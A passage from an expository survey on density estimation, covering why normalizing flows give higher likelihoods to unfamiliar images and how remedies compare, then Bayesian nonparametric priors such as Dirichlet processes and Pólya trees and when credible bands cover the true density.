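Part of the explanation is that house numbers are simpler. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) analyses this through entropy. Let $P$ be the distribution of familiar data, $Q$ that of unfamiliar data, and $p_\theta$ the model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P),$$

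where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $H$ the entropy. If the unfamiliar data have much lower entropy, the whole expression can be negative even when the model is perfect. For instance, let $P$ be a standard Gaussian and $Q$ a Gaussian with the same centre and half the standard deviation. The divergence of $Q$ from the perfect model is 0.318 and the entropy difference is −0.693, so $Q$ has the higher average log density by 0.375 per dimension. Nalisnick and colleagues found much the same arrangement in their images: the house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that likelihood falls steadily as images become more complex.

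*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) is the best example here of understanding a flow's internals. Each coupling layer leaves some pixels unchanged and uses them to compute a shift and a scale for the rest. A large scale raises the likelihood, but only if the shift first cancels most of the pixel's value, since otherwise the result lands far out in the Gaussian's tail. Each layer therefore learns to predict the pixels it changes. When the pixels are split in a checkerboard pattern, it can predict them from their neighbours, which have similar colours in almost any picture. The flow trained on clothing predicted the pixels of handwritten digits just as easily.

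They then removed the neighbouring pixels by making each layer change the top or bottom half of the picture using the other half. The later layers still reconstructed halves of digits, which were absent from the training data. They could do this only because the first layer encoded information about one half in the other, where later layers could decode it. Narrowing the network to block these shortcuts improved the ranking but did not fully fix it. Training on features from an image classifier instead of on pixels helped more. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 features ranked a CIFAR-10 image above a house number 73% of the time.

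Kirichenko and colleagues also proved that for any bounded density, there is another with the same value at every training point and an arbitrarily high value at any finite set of other points. The training loss therefore does not determine a flow's density away from the training data. That density depends on the flow's architecture and training procedure.

It is also puzzling that the models never generate the images to which they assign such high density. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, point out that probability is density times volume, and that simple images may occupy almost no volume. They illustrate this with a mixture of two thin clouds in three dimensions. The main cloud is a flat sheet, extended in two directions, and the other is a needle, extended in one. If the standard deviation is 1 in the extended directions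 and $10^{-7}$ in the thin ones, and the needle holds one millionth of the probability, then the density at the needle's centre is ten times that at the sheet's centre, but only one sample in a million comes from the needle.

The high density is an error if the two datasets' distributions do not overlap, but researchers dispute whether they do. Kamkari and colleagues find it very plausible that no image belongs to both datasets. If so, the true density at a house number is essentially zero and the model is wrong there, but the volume involved is so small that the error barely affects the training loss. Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical because the slightest noise makes the distributions overlap, and then even the true density could be high. The image experiments alone cannot settle the dispute, since nobody knows the true density of photographs. Both groups agree that a high density does not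 show that an input resembles the training data.

### How the remedies fared

One remedy uses the fact that a model's samples need not fall where its density is highest. In 3,072 dimensions, samples from a standard Gaussian lie about 55 units from the centre, although the density at the centre is $e^{1536}$ times higher than at a typical sample. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. Its test compares the average log likelihood of a batch of images with the average over the training set. With the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten.

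The test fails when the two sets of likelihoods overlap. For a flow trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images clustered around the same value as those of CelebA images, and no threshold could separate them. The test also depends on density values, so a change of variables can defeat it. After the transformation that makes the data uniform, every image has the same density and passes. Kirichenko and colleagues object that a batch drawn entirely from one source is rare in practice.

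*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compared several remedies on single images, using one type of flow. The table gives results for five of the paper's ten pairs of datasets. Each number is the chance that the method gives a higher familiarity score to a randomly chosen familiar image than to a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The likelihood ratio divides the flow's density by that of a second model meant to capture generic image features.

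| Trained on, tested against | Raw likelihood | Typicality in the latent space | Typicality of the likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, celebrities | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Clothing, digits | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Celebrities, CIFAR-10 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
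| Digits, clothing | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

Every density-based method in the table does worse than guessing on at least one pair. Typicality fixes the well-known failure with house numbers but causes failures on other pairs. Scores for raw likelihood also vary with the model and how the images are prepared. On clothing against digits, Kamkari and colleagues' flow scored 0.07, while Kim and Yoon's scored 0.88.

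The last column measures how closely an image resembles the training images in the features of a pretrained classifier, without using a density. Kim and Yoon's method adds noise to each image, with more noise for less similar images, and then computes the flow's likelihood. It scored 0.99 on house numbers. A variant that gave the flow only the noise, without the image, did equally well, so such a detector can succeed without its density estimator processing the image at all. Kim and Yoon conclude that the flow's likelihood depends more on entropy than on the content of the image.

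Kamkari and colleagues did better using only the density model. They count an input as familiar only if its likelihood is high and the model spreads probability around it in enough directions, a number they estimate from the flow's Jacobian. This raised the score from 0.06 to 0.94 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, but the score was only 0.66 on CIFAR-10 against celebrities. These scores use the best pair of thresholds at each false-alarm rate, which a user could not identify without examples of the unfamiliar data.

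A density model that fits better does not necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports an experiment with Gaussian mixtures fitted to a classifier's features of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As the researchers replaced the fitted covariance step by step with a trivial one, the model's fit got worse and its detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved. The paper concludes that generative models are not a principled solution to out-of-distribution detection. Conversely, a failed likelihood test is not clear evidence that the density is wrong. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that its own test worked well on the same kinds of model. It also found that some models rank unfamiliar images correctly even though their densities for those images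 can be inaccurate.

Disagreement between models looks more promising, since separately trained networks might differ most where they have no data. Nalisnick and colleagues first tried averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models, but the house numbers still received higher likelihoods, by almost the same margin. Averaging discards the disagreement. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, kept it by subtracting the variance of the log likelihood across an ensemble from its average. They reported good detection, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the result in their typicality study.

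For flows whose volume term is the same for every input, Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the likelihood gap between images of house numbers and CIFAR-10 images. The formula gives the house numbers the higher likelihood whatever the network's weights are. If the approximation holds, every member of an ensemble ranks the two datasets the same way, and so does every network in a posterior over the weights. The size of the gap can still vary between networks, but comparing their rankings would not reveal the problem.

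*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises earlier methods for reducing a model to one or a few numbers. It instead compares batches of data by the likelihood at each node of a probabilistic circuit, which is a network of weighted sums and products of simple distributions.

### Low density and uncertainty

A low density means that the model puts little probability per unit of volume at that point, in the units chosen. The uncertainty in that value is separate, and a low density can be known more precisely, relative to its size, than a high one. If a Gaussian with known standard deviation 1 is fitted to a million draws, the fitted density four standard deviations from the centre is only 0.00013, but its standard error is about 0.4% of that value. With ten draws, the density one standard deviation from the centre is 0.24, and its standard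 error is nearly a third of that value.

In a histogram, density and uncertainty are related because each bar depends only on the points in its own bin. In the earlier ten-bin example, the standard error of the bar of height 1.5 was about 8% of its height. A bin with only four of the 1,000 points would have a height of 0.04 and a standard error of about half that. A low bar therefore has a large relative error but a small absolute one. In a flow, the same weights determine the density everywhere, so a region with no training data can receive a high density, as the house numbers did. Using the flow's density as a measure of its confidence would therefore mean trusting it most on images absent from its training data.

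The uncertainty has to come from the spread of candidate densities. This spread is easiest to interpret for the probability of a region of practical interest, such as the share of patients with two high test results. If the model estimates that share at 3%, a posterior can give a range around it, and neither the estimate nor the range depends on the units or the latent coordinates.

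## How do Bayesian nonparametric priors describe a whole density?

A Beta distribution can describe uncertainty about one probability, such as the share of patients with two high test results. A density fixes the probability of every region, and those probabilities must be consistent. The probability of an interval's left half, for example, must equal the sum of the probabilities of its two quarters. A Bayesian nonparametric prior is a probability distribution over whole distributions, all of which satisfy these constraints, and its complexity can grow with the data. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems*, Ferguson (1973) wanted such a prior to cover a wide range of distributions and give a computable posterior, but warned that gaining one property can mean losing the other.

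Ten data points between 0 and 1 are enough to compare the main priors: 0.03, 0.07, 0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.22, 0.42, 0.47, 0.60 and 0.90. Eight are in the left half, and six of those are in the leftmost quarter.

### The Dirichlet process

Ferguson's prior, the Dirichlet process, needs a base distribution, which is the analyst's initial guess, and a positive number $\alpha$, which sets how many data points that guess counts as. However the range is divided into regions, the process gives their probabilities a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to several shares that add up to one. Each region's parameter is $\alpha$ times its probability under the base distribution. To update on data, we add the number of points in each region to its parameter. With a uniform base and $\alpha = 1$, the probability of the leftmost quarter has the prior Beta(0.25, 0.75). If six of ten data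 points fall in that quarter, the posterior is Beta(6.25, 4.75), with a mean of 57% and a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

The Dirichlet process therefore makes questions about regions easy to answer, but it does not produce a density. The stick-breaking construction in *A Constructive Definition of Dirichlet Priors* (Sethuraman, 1994) shows that this is because all the probability falls on individual points. The construction starts with a stick of length 1, which stands for the total probability. It breaks off a random fraction, drawn from Beta(1, $\alpha$), and puts that much probability on a single point drawn from the base distribution. It then breaks a new random fraction off the remaining piece, puts it on a second random point, and continues forever. If the first three fractions are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the first three points get probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.09, which leaves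 0.21 for all the others.

Every draw is thus a set of separate spikes, even when the base distribution is smooth. Two observations from the same draw are exactly equal with probability $1/(1 + \alpha)$ on average. When $\alpha = 1$, this probability is one half, and the prior probability that ten observations are all different, as ours are, is one in 3.6 million. Ferguson gave an example of the problem this causes when we test whether data are uniform against the alternative of a Dirichlet process with a uniform base. The Bayesian test rejects uniformity only if two observations are exactly equal, however unevenly the data are spread.

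### Mixtures of smooth bumps

Lo (1984), in *On a Class of Bayesian Nonparametric Estimates*, obtained a density by replacing each spike with a smooth bump. If the stick-breaking weights are $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ and the spikes are at $\theta_1, \theta_2, \ldots$, the random density is

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} w_k\, K(x \mid \theta_k),$$

where $K$ is a known density such as a Gaussian. Discreteness is now useful, because data points that share a value of $\theta$ form a cluster. Given the clusters of the first $n$ points, the next point starts a new cluster with probability $\alpha/(\alpha + n)$ and otherwise joins an existing one, with a probability proportional to its size. The number of clusters therefore grows slowly with the data, and the analyst doesn't have to choose it in advance.

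In *Bayesian Density Estimation and Inference Using Mixtures*, Escobar and West (1995) applied such a model to the velocities of 82 galaxies. Several peaks in the density of velocities would suggest that the galaxies form clumps, each moving away from us at its own speed. Every Gaussian component had its own mean and variance. To compute the posterior, they ran a simulation for 1.5 million rounds, redrawing each galaxy's component given those of all the others, and kept every 150th round.

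With $\alpha = 1$, the posterior probability was 49% for five peaks and 29% for six. The number of components was less certain, with about 90% of the probability on five to nine. It also depended heavily on the prior. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 2 shifted the posterior towards more components without visibly changing the estimated distribution of velocities. The components are easy to describe, but the data constrain their number much less than the shape of the density. Escobar and West also caution that a component need not be a galactic cluster, since a skewed cluster may need two Gaussians to fit it. To show uncertainty, they preferred to plot 100 densities drawn from the posterior, because the edges of a pointwise band are not densities.

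Statisticians still use these mixtures. *Dirichlet Process Mixtures within Semiparametric Bayesian Networks* (2026), for example, uses them to estimate how the density of one variable depends on others.

### The logistic Gaussian process

Another way to build a random density is to start from a random smooth function. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian, usually with correlations that fade with distance. The logistic Gaussian process draws a function $g$ from it, takes the exponential to make it positive, and divides by the integral:

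$$p(x) = \frac{e^{g(x)}}{\int e^{g(t)}\,dt}.$$

Suppose $g$ rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 0.5$ and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. The integral of $e^g$ is $e - 1 \approx 1.72$, so the density is 0.58 at the ends and 1.58 in the middle. The prior on $g$ expresses how smooth the analyst thinks the density is. *Laplace approximation for logistic Gaussian process density estimation and regression* (2012) explains that without this prior, maximising the likelihood would again put a spike on every data point.

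The difficulty is the same integral that neural density estimators try to avoid. *Nonparametric Bayesian Density Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (2009) notes that nobody can generally integrate an infinite-dimensional random function, so practitioners approximate $g$ with finitely many numbers. *Finite-Rank Logistic Gaussian Processes with Exact Likelihood for Conditional Density Estimation* (2026) uses functions that are straight between neighbouring grid points, as in the example. The integral over each grid cell then has a simple formula, and the total computation is proportional to the number of cells. The likelihood is therefore exact for this restricted family of functions when the modelled variable is one-dimensional.

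*Goal-oriented adaptive sampling under random field modelling of response probability distributions* (2021) cites a proof that, under regularity assumptions, the posteriors of many such priors concentrate around the true density as data accumulate. But a value of $g$ is hard to interpret by itself, because raising $g$ in one place lowers the density everywhere else through the normalizing integral.

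### The Pólya tree

A Pólya tree describes a density through the probabilities of nested intervals. We split the interval from 0 to 1 in half, draw the left half's share of the probability from a Beta distribution, and give the rest to the right half. We then split each half the same way, drawing a new, independent share each time, and continue to finer levels. The probability of a small interval is the product of the shares on the path down to it, and its average density is that product divided by its width.

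Because the shares are independent, the data update each one separately. If a share has the prior Beta$(a, b)$, and $n_L$ of the points in its interval lie on the left and $n_R$ on the right, then

$$\theta \mid \text{data} \sim \text{Beta}(a + n_L,\; b + n_R).$$

Mauldin, Sudderth and Williams (1992), in *Polya Trees and Random Distributions*, built the tree from Pólya urns, which give it its name. In such an urn, one draws a ball, returns it, and adds another of the same colour. Every interval that splits has an urn that starts with $a$ balls for "left" and $b$ for "right", and each data point in the interval adds a ball for the side it falls on.

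For the ten points, suppose the first split has a Beta(1, 1) prior and each second-level split has a Beta(4, 4) prior. The first split has eight points on the left and two on the right, so its posterior is Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75. In the left half, six points fall in the first quarter and two in the second, so the posterior for that split is Beta(10, 6), with a mean of 0.625. The expected probability of the leftmost quarter is $0.75 \times 0.625 = 0.469$. Dividing by its width of 0.25 gives an average density of 1.88.

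To find the uncertainty, we need the mean square of each share. For a Beta$(a, b)$ variable this is $a(a+1)/[(a+b)(a+b+1)]$, which gives 0.577 for the first share and 0.404 for the second. Since the shares are independent, the mean square of their product is $0.577 \times 0.404 = 0.2333$. Subtracting the squared mean, 0.2197, leaves a variance of 0.0136, so the standard deviation is 0.117, or 0.47 in units of density. The same calculation for the other quarters gives the table below, with an ordinary four-bin histogram for comparison.

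| Quarter | Points | Histogram density | Tree: posterior mean | Tree: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 6 | 2.40 | 1.88 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The tree pulls the histogram towards the uniform density, which is the prior mean here, and shares information between neighbouring bins. For example, the second quarter contains only two points, but its estimate is above 1 because the left half as a whole is crowded. These standard deviations measure uncertainty about the density, not the spread of the data. With 1,000 points in the same proportions, the estimated density of the leftmost quarter would be 2.39, with a standard deviation of 0.06.

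The analyst can replace the uniform density with another guess. Lavine (1992), in *Some Aspects of Polya Tree Distributions for Statistical Modelling*, showed how to construct a tree whose average is any desired distribution. For example, centring the tree on a Gaussian pulls the estimate towards that Gaussian where data are scarce.

### Why the Beta parameters grow with depth

The change from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(4, 4) follows a common rule. *Two-sample Bayesian Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing* (2009) gives it as Beta$(cm^2, cm^2)$ at level $m$, and here $c = 1$. The third level would have Beta(9, 9), whose shares vary less around one half.

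Without this growth, a prior that uses Beta(1, 1) at every level puts nearly all the probability in a few extremely narrow spikes after twenty levels. Each split multiplies the density at a given point by twice the share of the side that contains it. This factor has mean 1, so the expected density stays at 1, but its mean square is 4/3, so the mean square of the density grows by a third at every level. The prior standard deviation of the density is about 4 after ten levels and 18 after twenty. The typical density shrinks because the logarithm of each factor averages −0.31, and after twenty levels the density at most points is around 0.002.

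*Exact Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference on Infinite Trees* (2009) notes that if the Beta parameters are the same at every level and the splitting never stops, the density does not exist anywhere. The limit is a fractal-like distribution in which no single point has positive probability. According to *Spike and Slab Pólya tree posterior distributions* (2019), a draw has a density if the sum $\sum_m 1/a_m$ converges, where Beta$(a_m, a_m)$ is the prior at level $m$. The sum converges for $a_m = m^2$ but not for a constant $a_m$. With $a_m = m^2$, the prior standard deviation of the density approaches about 0.89 as the tree gets deeper. Parameters that halve at every level give the Dirichlet process, which puts all its probability on separate spikes.

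In practice, analysts cut the tree off at a finite depth, and a finite tree always has a density. The growth rule still matters because without it the answer depends on the depth they chose.

The rule is also an assumption about smoothness. Beta$(m^2, m^2)$ carries as much weight as $2m^2$ data points, which is 50 points at the fifth level. If 1,000 points lie evenly across the interval, each split at the fifth level has about 62 of them, so the prior and the data count about equally. At the tenth level, the prior counts as 200 points and each split has about two. A real spike as narrow as a tenth-level interval would nearly vanish from the estimate unless it contained a large share of the data.

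Faster growth favours smoother densities. *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024) compares this choice to choosing the smoothness of a Gaussian process, and gives a rate at which the posterior converges to a true density that is smooth and bounded away from zero. The lecture notes *Nonparametric Bayesian Methods* warn that coverage is still not guaranteed.

### Reading the tree and choosing the partition

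A Pólya tree is unusually easy to interpret. In the posterior Beta(9, 3), for example, the prior contributed one to each parameter and the data contributed eight and two. Someone who distrusts the density in the leftmost quarter can trace it to two shares and the points used to estimate them. The posterior is also quick to compute, because counting points takes time proportional to the sample size and it needs no long simulation like the one for the galaxies.

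But the analyst chose the split points, and the estimate depends on them. The density in the table drops from 1.88 to 1.13 at 0.25 and to 0.50 at 0.5, though the ten points don't require jumps there. More levels would add more jumps, all at locations fixed before anyone saw the data.

Suppose a second analyst splits first at 0.4 and then splits the two pieces in half, at 0.2 and 0.7. To keep the prior mean uniform, the first split now has the prior Beta(0.8, 1.2), which has the same total weight as Beta(1, 1), and the other two keep Beta(4, 4). The first split has six points on the left and four on the right. Three of those four lie between 0.4 and 0.7, so the density there is

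$$\frac{1}{0.3} \times \frac{5.2}{12} \times \frac{7}{12} \approx 0.84.$$

At $x = 0.45$, the first tree gave 1.13 with a standard deviation of 0.40. The second tree's estimate differs by about 70% of a standard deviation, although the data and the strength of the prior are the same. Neither standard deviation accounts for the choice of partition.

The effect on hypothesis tests can be worse. Averaged over the first tree's prior, the ten points are 2.2 times as likely as under a uniform density, which is mild evidence against uniformity. Under the second tree, the ratio is 0.96, which is no evidence against uniformity. *Rubbery Polya Tree* (2012) suggests that this dependence on the partition is probably the main reason statisticians use Pólya trees much less than Dirichlet processes.

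One remedy is to put a prior on the partition too. If the two trees have equal prior probability, their posterior probabilities are 69% and 31%, a ratio of 2.2 to 0.96, and the averaged density at 0.45 is 1.04. Averaging over many trees smooths the jumps and includes uncertainty about the partition. The rubbery tree instead correlates the shares within each level so that the density varies more smoothly across the boundaries. These approaches work in one or a few dimensions, but Awaya and Ma (2020), in *Hidden Markov Pólya trees for high-dimensional distributions*, point out that they are hard to apply beyond that and usually need slow simulations.

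### Many dimensions

The traditional tree for $d$ variables halves every variable at each split, so each box has $2^d$ children. In ten dimensions, two levels of splitting make over a million boxes, so most of them are empty, as in a histogram. In an empty box, the prior alone determines how the probability divides further.

A better scheme splits one variable at a time and uses the data to choose which one. The optional Pólya tree, which Wong and Ma introduced in 2010, does this and can also stop splitting where nothing interesting remains. *Optional Pólya trees* (2021) describes its prior as a mixture of Pólya trees over random partitions. The computation is exact only if each cut falls at a fixed place, normally the middle of the box, so the method is still sensitive to the split points. Awaya and Ma say that the exact algorithm is practical only up to about ten dimensions.

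Their own model makes both the variable and the location of each cut random. In the experiments, a cut could fall at any of 31 evenly spaced locations across the box. When they gave these locations equal prior weight, the posterior tended to favour cuts close to the edge of a box, so they added a penalty on unbalanced splits that grows with the number of points in the box. Each box also has a hidden state that controls how tightly the Beta distribution concentrates around its mean, and so how smooth the density is there. This state depends on the parent box's state, which is why the model is called "hidden Markov". A fixed rule such as $m^2$ imposes the same smoothness everywhere, whereas this model can adapt to a density that is flat in one region and sharply detailed in another.

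There are too many possible trees to enumerate, so Awaya and Ma grow 1,000 candidates in parallel, one split at a time. They weight each candidate by how well it fits the data. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, Awaya and Ma resample, which tends to drop the poor ones. Splitting stops at a set depth or when a box holds fewer than five points. Once a tree is finished, they can compute the hidden states and the shares exactly. The running time grows linearly with the number of points and the number of dimensions.

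They tested the model on synthetic data with 10,000 points and 10 to 100 dimensions, scoring each method by the average log density it gave to new data. Averaged over 50 datasets, their model clearly beat a version restricted to middle cuts, the classical Pólya tree and a Dirichlet process mixture of Gaussians. In six dimensions, it also beat a kernel estimator. However, the test distribution suits the method because it consists of independent pairs of variables, each pair a mixture of two components with independent coordinates, and boxes with sides parallel to the axes describe such shapes well. The trees were also at most 15 levels deep, so in 100 dimensions each box restricts at most 15 variables and the model assumes a flat density in the rest. The score uses only the posterior mean, so it doesn't test whether the posterior has the right width.

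Awaya and Ma also compared blood cells from an HIV patient with those from a healthy donor, using 19 measurements on each of more than 250,000 cells. Their method produces a tree of cell groups, each defined by cuts on named measurements, and estimates how much the two people differ in each group. A biologist can read a group as a list of conditions. Flows provide no such description of their latent coordinates. However, many of the groups with the largest differences were very deep in the tree, so their lists of conditions are long. The displayed tree is only the most probable of those sampled, and another with nearly the same probability could group the cells differently.

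The remaining weakness is that the boxes have sides parallel to the axes. If two measurements are strongly correlated, the data form a diagonal ridge, which the tree has to approximate with a staircase of small boxes, each holding few points. Awaya and Ma suggest that slanted boundaries would be more efficient, but leave open how to compute the posterior for them. This is one reason to straighten the data with a neural network before dividing them with a tree, as Xu and colleagues do.

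## When does a Bayesian credible band cover the true density?

In the earlier Gaussian example, a poorly chosen prior cut the coverage of a 95% credible interval to 41% with 100 draws, but coverage recovered to 94% with 10,000 draws. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies this recovery for a correct model with a fixed number of parameters. A whole density has no fixed number of parameters, and in that case more data can make coverage worse.

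### Contraction without coverage

Theorists usually start by proving a weaker property, posterior contraction, which means that the posterior gathers around the true density $f_0$ at some rate $\varepsilon_n$ as the sample grows:

$$\Pi\big(\|f - f_0\|_\infty > M_n\,\varepsilon_n \mid X_1, \ldots, X_n\big) \to 0 \quad \text{for every } M_n \to \infty.$$

Here $\Pi$ is the posterior probability and $\|f - f_0\|_\infty$ is the largest gap between $f$ and $f_0$. The best possible rate depends on how smooth the true density is. A density has smoothness $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, if it changes by at most a constant times $h^\alpha$ over any distance $h$. If the constant is 1, a density of smoothness 1 can change by up to 0.01 over a distance of 0.01, and one of smoothness 1/2 can change by up to 0.1.

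Castillo (2017), in *Pólya tree posterior distributions on densities*, proved that a Pólya tree on the unit interval contracts at the best possible rate, $(\log n/n)^{\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$, if the true density stays above some positive constant and the Beta parameters at level $l$ are $l\,2^{2l\alpha}$. The analyst has to know $\alpha$ to set these parameters, and they grow much faster than under the $m^2$ rule. For $\alpha = 1$ they reach 5,120 at the fifth level, instead of 25.

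If the analyst builds the tree for smoothness 1 but the true density has smoothness 1/2, Castillo proved that the posterior still contracts, though with an exponent of 1/6 instead of the best possible 1/4. However, its bands are too narrow. With a million points, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the data outweigh the prior only for intervals wider than about 0.01, and the prior keeps the density nearly flat inside them. Each such interval holds about 10,000 points, so the posterior's spread is about 1%. But the true density can change by 0.1 inside the interval, which is ten times the spread. With a billion points, the error can be about 32 times the spread. As the sample grows, the coverage of the bands falls towards zero even though the posterior keeps getting closer to the true density.

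A contraction rate limits how far the posterior can be from the truth, but it sets no lower limit on the posterior's width.

### Why no band can adapt freely

Low (1997), in *On nonparametric confidence intervals*, showed that estimating the density's smoothness from the data and setting the width accordingly cannot work in general, whether or not the method is Bayesian.

Suppose we draw 1,000 points from the flat density on the unit interval and want an honest 95% interval for the density at 0.5, meaning one that contains the true value in at least 95% of datasets for every density with slopes up to 1. One such density has a triangular bump at 0.5, with height 0.1 and a base stretching 0.1 to each side. The whole curve is lowered by 0.01 to keep the total probability at one, so the peak is 1.09. Even the best test separates samples from the two densities by only about 0.75 standard deviations.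 The interval must contain 1.09 in at least 95% of datasets from the bumpy density, and because the datasets are so similar, it must also contain 1.09 in at least 81% of datasets from the flat one. It must contain 1, the true value, in at least 95% of datasets from the flat density. So in at least 76% of datasets from the flat density, the interval contains both values and is at least 0.09 wide.

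Detecting a bump that is ten times narrower and ten times lower takes about a thousand times as much data. With a thousand times as much data, the interval can therefore shrink only about tenfold. If we could rely on the density being extremely smooth, the interval could shrink almost 32-fold, the square root of 1,000.

Low's theorem holds for any number of derivatives $k$. If the declared class contains densities with only $k$ bounded derivatives, the average length of an honest interval shrinks no faster than $n^{-k/(2k+1)}$, even when the true density is infinitely differentiable. Some estimators can adapt, coming close to the best accuracy for whatever smoothness the density has, but the analyst can't tell from the data how accurate the estimate is. According to *On adaptive inference and confidence bands* (2012), honest adaptive bands are impossible even when the class combines only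 two levels of smoothness.

One response is to assume a level of smoothness and accept the width it implies. Another is to assume a shape. For instance, if we know that a density of waiting times only decreases, it cannot have an isolated bump, so the argument above fails. Low notes that intervals can adapt under such restrictions, and *Adaptive confidence intervals for regression functions under shape constraints* (Cai, Low and Xia, 2013) constructs adaptive intervals for monotone or convex regression curves.

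### Requiring the smoothness to show

A third response is to exclude the densities that cause the trouble, those that look smoother at the scales we can see than they are at finer ones. Giné and Nickl (2010), in *Confidence bands in density estimation*, require positive constants $c$ and $C$ such that

$$c\,h^{t} \;\le\; \sup_x |f_h(x) - f(x)| \;\le\; C\,h^{t}$$

for every width $h = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, \ldots$ below some limit. In the simplest case, $f_h$ is the density averaged over bins of width $h$. The upper bound is the usual smoothness assumption, with $t$ as the smoothness. The lower bound is new, and it requires the error from averaging to shrink no faster than it should for that smoothness. For the density $2x$ on the unit interval, the error is exactly $h$, so the condition holds with $t = 1$. A density that is almost flat when averaged over bins of width 0.01, but has sharp ripples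 a thousandth wide, can violate it.

Giné and Nickl use half the sample to choose the resolution, taking the coarsest one whose estimate differs from every finer estimate by no more than noise would explain. They build the band from the other half, at a resolution finer by a factor of order $(\log n)^2$, so that bias becomes negligible. With 10,000 points and ignoring constants, this undersmoothing makes the bins about 85 times narrower and the band about nine times as wide. Giné and Nickl do not recommend using the band without a thorough study of how it performs on finite samples.

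They defend the restriction by proving that the excluded densities are "nowhere dense", which means that any neighbourhood of densities contains a smaller one without any of them. Excluding them also doesn't change the best possible rate of estimation. *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (Bull, 2011) shows that some such restriction is unavoidable. But a nowhere dense set can still have high probability, and a user with one dataset can't check whether the true density is in it.

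### Widening the band and undersmoothing the prior

Bayesian methods that learn the smoothness from the data have the same limit. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, studied this limit in an idealized problem, the white-noise model. The model represents a function as an infinite list of coefficients, ordered from coarse features to fine ones, each observed with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$. Their prior gives coefficient $i$ a variance of $i^{-1-2\alpha}$, and they choose the $\alpha$ that makes the data most probable. The credible set is a ball around the posterior mean.

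They then constructed a fixed function, with long runs of zero coefficients, for which this method fails badly. At some sample sizes, noise hides all the nonzero coefficients after a run, so the function looks smoother than it is. The method then picks too large an $\alpha$ and reports too small a ball. Along that sequence of sample sizes, coverage tends to zero, even if the ball is widened by any fixed factor.

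To rule out such functions, Szabó and colleagues assume a "polished tail". For any position $N$, the sum of all squared coefficients from $N$ onwards must be at most a constant times the sum over the next block, say from $N$ to $2N$. If the squared coefficients are $i^{-3}$, the ratio of these sums is about 4/3 for large $N$, so the condition holds. It fails if the coefficients in the block are all zero but some later ones are not. For all functions with a polished tail, they proved that widening the credible balls by some fixed factor makes their coverage tend to 100%. The widened balls are honest, and their size still adapts to the smoothness. However, their coverage exceeds the stated level, so they are not 95% sets in the frequentist sense, and the widening factor depends on the constant in the assumption.

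Szabó and colleagues also argue that almost every function drawn from one of their priors has a polished tail, so anyone who accepts the prior should accept the polished-tail assumption. That is a good reply to a committed Bayesian, but not to someone who chose the prior for convenience.

An alternative to widening the bands is undersmoothing, which means using a prior rougher than the truth. With the same million points, suppose the true density has smoothness 1 and the Pólya tree is built for smoothness 1/2. The data now outweigh the prior down to intervals about 0.001 wide, each with about 1,000 points. The posterior spread is about 3% and the density changes by only 0.001 inside an interval, so the bands should cover. However, they are about three times as wide as those of a tree built for smoothness 1, and the estimate is noisier. The analyst also needs to know the true smoothness to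 undersmooth by the right amount, and not knowing it was the original problem.

### What is proved for Pólya trees

Castillo also proved that the posterior for the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability below each point, has the right shape and width in large samples. Its uncertainty shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, much faster than that of the density. The posterior is also centred correctly if the tree's assumed smoothness exceeds the true smoothness by less than 1/2, a condition that a tree built for smoothness 1/2 always meets. Credible ranges for the probability of an interval can therefore be trustworthy even when the band for the density is not.

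For the density itself, the strongest result is in *Optional Pólya trees*. The chance that the prior there splits an interval again falls exponentially with depth. The posterior contracts at nearly the best rate without being told the smoothness, and the Beta parameters can be the same at every level. To build a band, the authors keep every split that has a posterior probability above one half, draw the histogram on the resulting tree, and add a margin on each side of

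$$\sigma_n = v_n \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}\; 2^{d/2},$$

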